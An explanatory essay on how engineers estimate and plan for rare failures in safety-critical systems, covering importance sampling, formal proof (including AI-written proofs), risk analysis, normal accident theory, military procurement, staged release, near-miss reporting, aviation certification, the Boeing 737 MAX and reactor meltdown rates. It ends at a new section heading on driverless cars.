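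The method can give a badly wrong estimate if it samples some causes of failure too rarely, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls "under-coverage". Suppose low sun on a wet runway affects one landing in 1,000 and makes the same landing system fail on 1% of them. This adds ten failures per million landings, bringing the true total to 12. But the engineers are focusing on gusts, and their simulator includes low sun in only one landing in 100,000. In 999 out of 1,000 studies of 10,000 landings, they would see no failure from low sun, and the estimate would stay near two per million. In the remaining study, a single such failure would have a weight of 100 and push the estimate to about 10,000 per million. The method is correct on average over many studies, but the engineers will probably run only one.

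If a simulator simulates low sun too rarely, engineers could correct this by sampling it more often. If the simulator doesn't model the sun at all, changing the sampling won't help, because low sun never occurs and there is no result to reweight. A billion simulated landings would then give a very precise estimate of two failures per million, a sixth of the true rate.

### What formal proof has delivered

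A mathematical proof covers every input in its model, including those nobody thought of testing. Engineers write a specification of what the program must do in mathematical language. They then prove, step by step, that every possible run of the program satisfies the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. In the earlier example of a program that divides by the difference between two sensor readings, engineers would not have to suspect that equal readings are a problem, because they could not complete the proof without dealing with that case.

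Formal proof has been used to build working systems, including CompCert, which translates C programs into machine code, and seL4, the core of an operating system (*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, 2026). *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert allowed Airbus to cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%. Researchers using proof tools also found a bug in the standard sorting routines of Python and Java, two of the most widely used programming languages. Amazon engineers found a database bug that extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed.

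The main obstacle to formal proof was the labour it required. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly two lines of C per working day. Automated tools made some checks faster. Daniels and Tudor describe a trial in which three people, each using a different method, looked for 48 errors planted in six automotive functions. All three methods found all 48, but the one based on formal proof was 60–80% faster and also found an error that nobody had planted. The trial was small, and Tudor's company makes the formal-proof tool.

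### Proofs written by AI

Language models have since made proofs far easier to write. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that the models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. If a model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 produced verified programs for 58% of a set of benchmark problems.

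Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in October 2026. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification firm, started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude converted each test into a specification and proved that the program would not crash on any input below a size limit. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

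The guarantee covers only 239 points of entry into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of the Linux operating system running on a RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It applies to crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks but not to wrong answers, so a program that ignored its input and stopped at once would satisfy it. OpenNET reports a stronger result for one component, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows its published specification.

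A week later, the security company Zellic announced a proof covering everything a Linux process does while running one x86 program. Most desktop computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that because the proof is about machine code, it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. It still depends on the model of the processor, which normally leaves out flipped bits.

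As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise a body of code and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but distinguish finding bugs from showing that code is correct. If the same model writes the program's description, its specification and its proof, the checker can confirm only that the three agree. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. For the Warsaw A320, a proof would have confirmed only that the spoilers waited for weight on both main landing-gear legs, as specified.

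### Risk analysis and the charge against complexity

Probabilistic risk assessment includes the parts of a system that no proof covers, such as mechanical parts, operators and managers. In *Managing Failure Risks*, a National Academy of Engineering article, Paté-Cornell (2020) calls talk of "black swans" a poor excuse. She defends risk assessment as a way to find the chances of failure and compare safety measures, not to predict events. The analysis need not be elaborate, and she thinks nobody needs one to decide to maintain a car's brakes. Where extreme losses matter, she wants analysts to work out the probabilities and outcomes of whole scenarios, not just the most likely one.

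Leveson's strongest objection was that analysts multiply probabilities as if events were independent, when a management decision may have caused them all. Paté-Cornell's method addresses this by linking managers' decisions to operators' actions, and those actions to the equipment's performance. She blames operator errors mainly on negligent management, bad incentives and poor information, and cites the Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon oil-platform disasters.

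Including a shared cause of failure can greatly change an estimate. Suppose a plant has two safety systems, each out of order 1% of the time. An analyst who assumed the outages were independent would expect both systems to be out 0.01% of the time. But suppose the outages occur only when managers neglect maintenance, which they do 5% of the time, and that each system is then independently out 20% of the time. Both will be out 0.2% of the time, 20 times as often as the analyst expected. An analyst who includes the managers can calculate this if someone is willing to estimate how often they neglect maintenance.

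Paté-Cornell also rejects the claim that complexity by itself makes failure more likely. Fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, are more complex than older jets but safer. Spare components usually add both complexity and safety, though they help less if they fail together. Suppose a pump fails once in 1,000 demands, and a tenth of its failures have a cause that would also disable a second pump. With a second pump, the chance that both fail is about one in 9,900. That is much higher than the one in a million expected if the pumps failed independently, but about a tenth of the risk with a single pump.

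Her examples show that complexity does not always raise risk, which is evidence against Crutchfield's view that very complex systems are inevitably fragile. Complexity may still do harm, however. Newer aircraft also have better engines and better-trained crews, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the computers, and fly-by-wire made the accident on flight 72 possible. It is more useful to ask what a particular addition does. A second pump guards against a known failure, while an unnecessary software function adds new ways to fail and may not prevent any.

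Analysts also have to simplify. The Space Shuttle's heat shield had about 25,000 different tiles, and Paté-Cornell explains that the risk model grouped them into zones with similar characteristics. She advises analysts to check whether the results fit common sense and, if not, to find out whether the model or the intuition is wrong.

### Failures that nobody listed

Each method makes its own assumption about failures that are missing from the engineers' list.

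| Method | Assumption about unlisted failures |
|---|---|
| Probability of fault-freeness | Past products show how often such faults remain after careful development |
| Step-by-step service | Their causes will occur as often in the next period as in the record so far |
| Importance sampling | Conditions missing from the simulator never occur |
| Formal proof | Unlisted inputs are covered if they are in the model, and nothing outside it affects the result |
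| Probabilistic risk analysis | They add little to the total risk, unless analysts set aside a probability for them |

Importance sampling and proof thus do not quantify the risk of failures outside their models. The fault-freeness argument includes unanticipated failures, but their frequency is estimated from earlier products and service. The argument is therefore stronger for a cautious update of a familiar design than for a new kind of system or an old one in a new environment.

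## The case for planning on failures that testing has missed

Engineers who cannot reliably quantify the risk of failures they haven't anticipated can still influence what happens when one occurs. The argument for planning on such failures is that some will always get past testing, so policy should aim to limit their harm and speed recovery as well as prevent them.

Limiting harm can also make a system easier to test. Suppose a disaster must happen less than once in 100 million hours. Showing this directly, at 99% confidence, takes 460 million hours without a failure. If a separate shut-off can stop a failure from becoming a disaster, engineers can test the two parts separately. Showing that the main system fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 460,000 hours without a failure, and showing that the shut-off fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 takes about 4,600 simulated demands without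 a failure. Multiplying the two figures gives one disaster in 100 million hours. The calculation holds only if the shut-off detects the failure and nothing disables both systems at once.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow thought that in some systems nobody could guarantee that condition. He developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in 1979. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he attributes the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the combination produced readings that were correct yet misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

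Perrow blames two properties. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see, perhaps because the parts sit close together or share a component. *Tight coupling* means events follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for anyone to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so a failure spreads but everyone understands it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. Perrow says nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft have both properties.

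A complex system has too many combinations of parts to analyse them all. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion sets of four. If each part affected only the next, as on an idealised assembly line, there would be only 999 links to check.

Perrow uses "normal" to mean built into the system, however rare. He doubts that better management can remove the problem, because the two properties require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from a centre that can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions from operators close enough to understand an odd local failure. He advises society to abandon, sharply scale back or redesign any such system that could kill hundreds of people at once. Redesign can reduce efficiency, and he cites reports that Canada's reactors are safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

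Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were all avoidable and resulted from large mistakes. He also explains why failures seldom become catastrophes. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with similar potential, but they lacked the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly. Warnings also matter. Nobody warned the people below the Vaiont dam in Italy, and by Perrow's count 3,000 of them died. People below the Teton dam in the United States had a few hours' notice, and only a few died. The two valleys differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that what happens after a failure can greatly affect how many people die.

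### Organisations that seldom fail

From the late 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Their cases included two US aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system. They credited the good safety records to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to let the people nearest a problem decide, so that on a carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing.

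Accident records are evidence against Perrow's argument, though not decisive evidence. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that nuclear weapons and airliners both fall in his most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners seldom crash. Mining, which he rates as less complex and less tightly coupled, has always been dangerous. Perrow could reply that he claims only that accidents are inevitable, not that they are frequent, but then no safety record could be evidence against him. He also conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled some industries were partly from their accidents, which would make his argument circular.

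The rival research has a similar flaw. Bourrier (2011) notes that the researchers decided at the start which organisations counted as highly reliable. They therefore could not show that less safe organisations lacked the same habits. They also studied unusually favourable cases. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, and its crew works with technology that has changed slowly over decades. Leveson and colleagues add that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. This supports Perrow's advice about redesign more than the claim that good habits can keep a tightly coupled system safe.

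The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral judge, Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. But Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses could be evidence either that the country was lucky or that its safeguards worked well.

Statistical tests of normal accident theory are scarce. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) found very few since Perrow's book appeared in 1984. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries over five years and found a significant link between a refinery's resources and its reliability. Wolf treats resources as a sign of looser coupling because they provide slack. A supporter of the rival theory could instead attribute the link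 to better training and maintenance at well-funded refineries.

The evidence suggests that engineers can choose, at least in part, how tightly to couple the parts of a system, and that looser coupling usually makes the system slower or less efficient. The evidence does not show that accidents are inevitable in any whole industry.

### Danzig's warning to the US military

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, reached a conclusion close to Perrow's about new military technology. In a 2018 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, he argues that complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies, such as artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and autonomous weapons, will produce accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage.

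American forces pursue technological superiority partly to deter enemies, but Danzig writes that deterrence reduces "attacks, not accidents". Superiority may even add to the danger, because rivals soon copy an invention and may handle it with less care and money. He believes nobody can reliably estimate the resulting risks, so he bases his case on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks.

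Danzig sees little and declining benefit in the usual safeguard, which is to keep a human "in the loop" to approve any use of force. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, based partly on an interview with him, explains that a missile-defence crew sees only what its computers display. If a computer mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, an operator who relies on the display has no independent way to catch the error. If the computer misidentified one aircraft in 1,000, an independent observer who caught nine of every ten mistakes would cut the error rate to one in 10,000, while an operator who caught only one in ten would cut it to about one in 1,100.

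This is a good argument against relying on human approval, but people can also rescue a system after it has failed. At Three Mile Island, someone who arrived two hours into the accident had time to see what the operators had missed and, in Perrow's view, may have prevented a complete meltdown. A missile crew rarely has that much time.

Danzig wants designers to provide for recovery from the start, because adding controls becomes very expensive once people depend on a technology. He suggests built-in off switches, like the one that made the Stuxnet computer worm stop working after a set date, and "red teams" of outsiders who look for what the designers have missed. He also wants the military to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks. His most demanding proposal is to work with rivals such as China and Russia on reporting systems, shared controls and joint contingency plans, since an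 escaped pathogen would not stay within one country.

He also reprints questions that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, asks before it starts a programme. They can be paraphrased as follows:

- How long would a major rival take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and how long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the 2000s take?
- Would the United States regret having developed it if someone leaked, stole or copied it, and would any head start last?
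- How might foreign intelligence services misread the programme, and what would reduce that risk?
- Can defences come before the offensive uses, or alongside them?
- Can designers make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- What could a red team do to help answer these questions, and whose opinion would carry weight?

The second question is the most useful for Danzig's purpose, because it makes officials consider losing control before they build anything. But most of the list concerns theft and rivals, and none of the questions is directly about the technology malfunctioning in American hands, an accident that deterrence cannot prevent.

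### Accidents that begin in procurement

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that studies of military accidents start too late, after the equipment is in use. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he traces the accidents to how armed forces buy software. They typically use a "waterfall" process, in which contractors complete the requirements, design and programming in turn, and the people who will use the system try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much.

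The Patriot error of 1991 is one of his examples. Engineers already knew of the error and had written a correction, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long periods without restarting it. They had foreseen the failure and dismissed it, and talking to the crews could have corrected their assumption.

Ding studies four other cases by *process tracing*, which means working out what evidence each theory would predict and looking for it in the historical record. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers had attributed to complexity or poor training.

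In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display gave the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar equipment in the Vietnam War, had argued in the 1970s for showing the rate of change. He recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours.

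In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Training exercises had shown that the system was poor at telling friend from foe. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls had confused the crew about who was steering. When the Navy surveyed its crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

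The fourth case is a success. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force planned flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which developed programs in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team repaired it within 12 hours.

Ding makes a strong case that several of these hazards were known or easy to discover, so complexity alone cannot explain them. His claim that the buying process was the main cause is less convincing, because the waterfall process was the military's usual one and must also have produced many systems that caused no accident. Perrow warns of the same mistake in accident investigations, which blame certain conditions without checking the plants that had the same conditions and ran safely. Ding recognises that one success in a single short mission is too little evidence to settle the question.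 He also grants that one of the 2003 shootings fits Perrow's theory well, because Patriot radars working close together produced false missile tracks that would have been hard to predict.

Leveson objects to this remedy, calling it nonsensical to start building safety-critical software before specifying what it must do, which is common in "agile" methods. She credits careful requirements for the very low error rate of the Space Shuttle's software. Ding himself doubts that agile methods suit nuclear command. The two views can be reconciled, since the Navy could have consulted radar operators about the altitude display and still written a strict specification.

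### Containing a failure

An expert quoted by Ding said that the McCain's navigation system should have gone to smaller ships first. This approach is called *staged release*: a few users receive a new system before everyone else. Suppose a new program fails once in 10,000 hours on average. If 10,000 machines receive it together, they will have about 24 failures on the first day. If 100 machines run it for a week first, they will have fewer than two failures on average, with an 81% chance of at least one.

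The trial week will probably miss a rarer fault. If the program fails once in 10 million hours, the week has only a 0.2% chance of revealing it. Staging still limits the damage if a shared trigger, such as a particular date, arrives during that week, because the failure affects 100 machines instead of 10,000. But staging also delays the new version, and the delay can cause harm when that version fixes a dangerous fault in the old one.

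Independent backups add expense, weight and maintenance, and can encourage people to take risks. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in Challenger's booster rockets. Managers launched in cold weather partly because they expected the second ring to hold if the first failed, but the first ring's failure led to the second's. Leveson and colleagues rank backup parts among the least effective and most expensive safety measures. They prefer to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one, or to separate the parts so that a failure cannot spread.

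A shut-off needs a safe state to put the system into. The carrier sailor's authority works because the sailor can use it only to abort a landing, and the sky around a carrier is usually empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may climb towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Shutting down can also cut off a service that people need, so operators have to weigh false alarms against missed dangers.

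*Rollback*, a return to an earlier version, avoids some of this cost if the earlier version is safe and still works with the rest of the system. One example is the A320 recall of 2025, which began when somebody noticed a precursor. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes Airbus as describing a brief, limited loss of altitude with the autopilot still engaged. But 29 days later EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, issued an emergency order for the fleet, and nobody can know whether it prevented a crash. According to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft soon remained unmodified, and American airlines had little disruption.

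### Learning from near misses

The airline industry learned to share such warnings after failing to share one in 1974. On 1 December that year, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people (Werfelman, 2024). NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) recounts that the same approach chart had misled a United Airlines crew six weeks earlier, and they had narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots and the US aviation regulator, but there was no system for quickly warning other airlines.

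The regulator responded by paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system. Pilots could admit mistakes to a neutral agency, and the rules gave them some immunity from punishment. In its first 20 years, the system handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing who sent them and issued over 2,500 alerts, about one for every 135 reports.

The National Academies committee that studied precursors in 2004 warned that a high threshold for reports excludes events nobody expected to matter, while a low one overwhelms staff with false alarms. The committee believed that reporting programmes often pay for themselves, but knew of no comprehensive study of their costs and benefits.

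Analysts can also use near misses to test the assumptions in a risk model. In the earlier example of two safety systems that were each out of order 1% of the time, an analyst who assumed the outages were independent would expect both systems to be out on the same day about once in 27 years. Three such days in one year would be strong evidence of a common cause, and that evidence could be available long before an accident.

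A precursor is ambiguous, however, because it shows both that something went wrong and that no disaster followed. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, pieces of insulating foam had often struck the shuttle during launch, and NASA's staff had come to see these strikes as unlikely to endanger the crew, or as an acceptable risk. Investigators found strikes on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. But by the formula for failure-free tests, about 65 harmless strikes show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 20 would be fatal.

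Whether anyone acts on a warning also depends on the organisation. In a letter published alongside Frosch's notes on collapse, the sociologist Ron Westrum describes workplaces ruled by fear, where managers are more likely to "fix" the person who reports a problem than the problem itself. He calls his observations impressionistic.

### Liability and insurance

Companies that must pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them, and insurers can charge less to those that investigate near misses. But liability can also discourage reporting. The National Academies committee explains that a written warning may become evidence in court that a company knew of a danger and did nothing. Some companies therefore prefer to pass on warnings by word of mouth. Legal protection for reports reduces the fear of putting warnings in writing, but risks making it harder for victims to prove negligence.

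Liability is also weakest as a deterrent for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a plant with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Since the company cannot lose more than it owns, its own expected loss is at most $1 million a year, and on purely financial grounds it would have reason to spend no more than that on prevention.

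Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap if insurers inspect carefully. Perrow describes a large reinsurer that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by assessing risks, so it cut its inspection staff and took on more dangerous properties. Its trading gains more than covered the extra claims, but the public faced more fires and explosions.

### Does planning for failure excuse weak testing?

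Critics worry that people who expect failures will stop trying to prevent them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls it a common misconception that disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. Perrow's figures of speech can give this impression, but he says that preventable component failures are vastly more common than the "normal" accidents such interactions cause, and he blames the component failures partly on pressure to produce.

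The worry is justified, because a backup that catches nine failures out of ten achieves nothing if managers respond by letting the main system fail ten times as often. The second ring on Challenger shows that a backup can influence such decisions. The best safeguard is not to rely on a backup until engineers have tested it too. This is easier than waiting for rare failures, because engineers can trigger a shut-off or restore an old version as often as they like. A company that has never rehearsed its recovery plan has no more evidence that the plan works than it would have for an untested program.

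### Harms that allow no recovery

Recovery is not possible after some failures. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after an accidental launch or be sure of containing an escaped pathogen, and a staged release does not help if the first failure is catastrophic. Leveson concludes that designers should keep technology they cannot assure, including AI, out of nuclear command systems. Perrow would go further and abandon some systems. That choice has drawbacks too, since a country that gives up nuclear power must get its electricity some other way or use less.

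Even so, planning for failure has helped to prevent accidental nuclear explosions. Leveson credits simple mechanical devices and three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Weapon designers shield the detonators from stray electricity (isolation), require an arming signal unlike anything an accident would produce (incompatibility), and use parts that stop working before a fire can breach the shielding (inoperability). Designers assume that a bomber carrying the weapons may crash or burn. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Both accidents scattered radioactive material, but neither caused a nuclear explosion.

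## What aircraft, reactors and driverless cars show

Planning for failure would matter less if engineers could know, before a system enters service, that it will almost never fail. Aircraft makers and reactor builders have long claimed to know this, and developers of driverless cars now face demands for the same assurance. Service records from all three industries help show how far such claims can be trusted.

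### One failure in a billion hours

American regulations sort an airliner's possible failures by severity and require the worst to be the rarest. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines this as a failure that nobody expects to happen during the combined working life of all aircraft of that type. *AC 25.1309-1*, a reference article on the FAA's guidance, gives the corresponding figure as one in a billion per flight hour.

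Regulators reached the figure of one in a billion by rough arithmetic. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. To match that record, a new design could have no more than one serious accident caused by its systems in ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

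For a large fleet, this number is less strict than the wording, because a failure that just meets the limit would still occur about once every 46 years among 6,000 airliners.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers test its parts and combine the results in a model. If two parts each fail on one flight in 10,000, independently of each other, both will fail on one flight in 100 million. Engineers accept software in the safety analysis without a measured failure rate, provided its developers have completed the checks that DO-178C requires. It requires more checks for programs that could do more harm.

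Daniels and Tudor defend this practice with its service record. By 2021, 27,012 commercial jets were in service, and no investigation had blamed the loss of one in passenger service on software that followed the standard but failed to implement its own requirements.

Flying as a whole is also very safe. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. If the average flight lasts two hours, that is one fatal accident in about 12 million flight hours from all causes, including pilot error and bad weather. Aircraft systems alone therefore seem to meet the allowance of one accident in ten million hours.

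The record cannot confirm the limit for each separate failure, since that would take billions of failure-free hours on one aircraft type.

### Downer's aviation paradox

Downer, the sociologist who studied Aloha flight 243, thinks the predictions have usually come true, but not because of the tests and models behind them. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that a test is informative only if it resembles service in every way that matters, and that nobody can list them all.

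The FAA tests whether an engine can survive bird strikes by firing birds into it from a cannon. It uses freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still dispute what kind of bird to use, how many and at what speed. Calculations that rely on an aircraft's spare engines raise similar doubts, because birds fly in flocks and an exploding engine can damage the rest of the aircraft. These doubts hardly affect a claim that something fails less than once in 1,000 hours, but they can undermine a claim that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

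Downer argues that regulators rely on the record of earlier aircraft, even if the paperwork implies otherwise. They judge that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old. This works because jetliners change very little from one model to the next. Lighter composite materials and fly-by-wire controls would have saved airlines fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used both for decades.

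Stable designs also make accidents more instructive. A large fleet flies enough hours to expose faults that no test would find, and investigators work hard to explain each one. The lessons tend to be very specific, such as how metal cracks around one arrangement of rivets in salty air, so they remain useful only if later aircraft have similar designs.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, lacked these advantages. Its speed required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. Downer puts the Boeing 737's total over the same period at 232 million.

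Concorde had no fatal accident for 24 years, and then one crashed on take-off from Paris in July 2000. A single crash is limited evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the fatal accident rate runs from one in two million flights to one in 9,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is worse than today's average for airliners. Without the crash, 50,000 safe flights would have shown only that the rate was below one in 17,000.

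Downer's account is weakest in its idea of a stable design. He treats the move to composites as a cautious step, although he cites research in which many aviation engineers called it radical. If people classify a change as cautious only after it has worked, the theory can explain any record. A fair test needs an aircraft that its maker and regulator regarded as a modest update before anyone knew how it would perform.

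### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from a design that had been in service since 1968, but gave it larger engines, mounted further forward. These tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

MCAS read the angle from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a falsely steep reading, MCAS would push the nose down, and it could do so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

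Boeing had considered this malfunction in its safety analysis and rated it "major", two levels below catastrophic. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it, as they would a runaway tail motor on earlier 737s. In the simulator, Boeing tested the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. A real sensor failure also set off a stall warning and gave conflicting readings of speed and altitude, so the pilots faced several apparent emergencies at once.

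On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The crew on that aircraft's previous flight had survived the same malfunction. In December the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. Regulators then grounded the fleet, which had crashed twice in roughly half a million flights, or about once in every 250,000.

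MCAS activated falsely three times in well over a million flight hours, which is within the limit regulators set for a "major" failure, once in 100,000 flight hours. The mistake was in the assumed consequences of a false activation. Testing MCAS against its requirements would not have revealed this mistake because, as Daniels and Tudor note, the software did what the requirements specified.

The MAX both supports Downer's theory and shows how hard it is to apply. The old 737's record was good evidence about the parts that had not changed, but not about MCAS. It may even have misled the analysts, who expected pilots to react as they had to older malfunctions. Nobody had a way to measure whether the new aircraft was similar enough to the old one. Learning from the first crash was also too slow to prevent the second.

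The FAA has since changed its general rules for these analyses, and *System Safety Assessments* (2024) cites accidents and incidents in service as one reason.

### Counting meltdowns

Reactor builders also test parts and combine the results in a model, but they have far less experience to check the answer against. In 1975 WASH-1400, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (years of operation added up over all reactors). The Commission later set a goal of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. Westinghouse calculated about one case in two million reactor-years for its newer AP1000 design.

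The observed rate of serious meltdowns is higher. Downer cites one estimate of a meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years and another of one every 1,300 to 3,600. The rate depends on what one counts. Commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and have added roughly 6,000 since without another meltdown.

| What counts as a meltdown | Number | Rate up to 2011 | Rate up to 2026 |
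|---|---|---|---|
| Each accident (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 6,800 |
| Each reactor in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Those five and six smaller partial meltdowns | 11 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,900 |

If the WASH-1400 estimate had been right for every reactor, the expected number of meltdowns by 2011 would have been 0.7, and the chance of three or more accidents would have been 4%. Counting the five reactors as separate accidents lowers the chance to about one in 1,000, but that exaggerates the evidence, because a single tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima. At the Commission's goal of one in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents would have been 18%, so the record does not rule out that rate.

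Defenders of the nuclear industry often leave accidents at other types of reactor out of the safety record, and after Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts repeatedly said that those designs had little bearing on plants elsewhere. Under the WASH-1400 estimate, leaving out Chernobyl alone raises the probability of the remaining record from 4% to 16%. But Downer points out that if accidents at different reactors are irrelevant, so are the years those reactors ran safely. Fukushima is also harder to exclude than Chernobyl, because one of the two plants that WASH-1400 analysed had a boiling-water reactor of the same family.

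Even if 400 reactors, roughly the number running in 2011, had all started in 1954 and never had an accident, their record would not have shown an accident rate below one in a billion hours. By 2011 they would have accumulated 200 million hours, enough to show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below one in 67 million hours. Confirming the AP1000's figure would take about six million reactor-years without core damage, or 15,000 years with 400 reactors of that design.

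Experience with reactors is also divided among very different designs. Some reactors use ordinary water under pressure, some let it boil, and others use heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to the local risk of earthquakes and floods. General lessons, such as not putting all the backup generators underground, apply widely, but specific lessons of the kind that have improved aircraft often apply to no other reactor.

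France comes closest to the airlines' approach, with more than 50 pressurised-water reactors in a few standard designs. Its operator can apply a lesson from one plant to many others, but the plants also share weaknesses. After inspectors found cracks in the pipes of one reactor in late 2021, the operator shut down about a dozen for checks or repairs. Even with standard designs, a fleet this small gains experience slowly. At about 55 reactor-years a year, it would need more than 500 years without core damage to demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years.

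Downer's argument mainly shows that nobody can check the official estimates of reactor reliability. He expects reactors to be less reliable than those estimates predict, but none of this proves that they are dangerous. He suggests studying the consequences of a meltdown as well as its probability, and reconsidering whether to build several reactors on one site, where the failure of one can endanger the others.

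### How many miles are enough?

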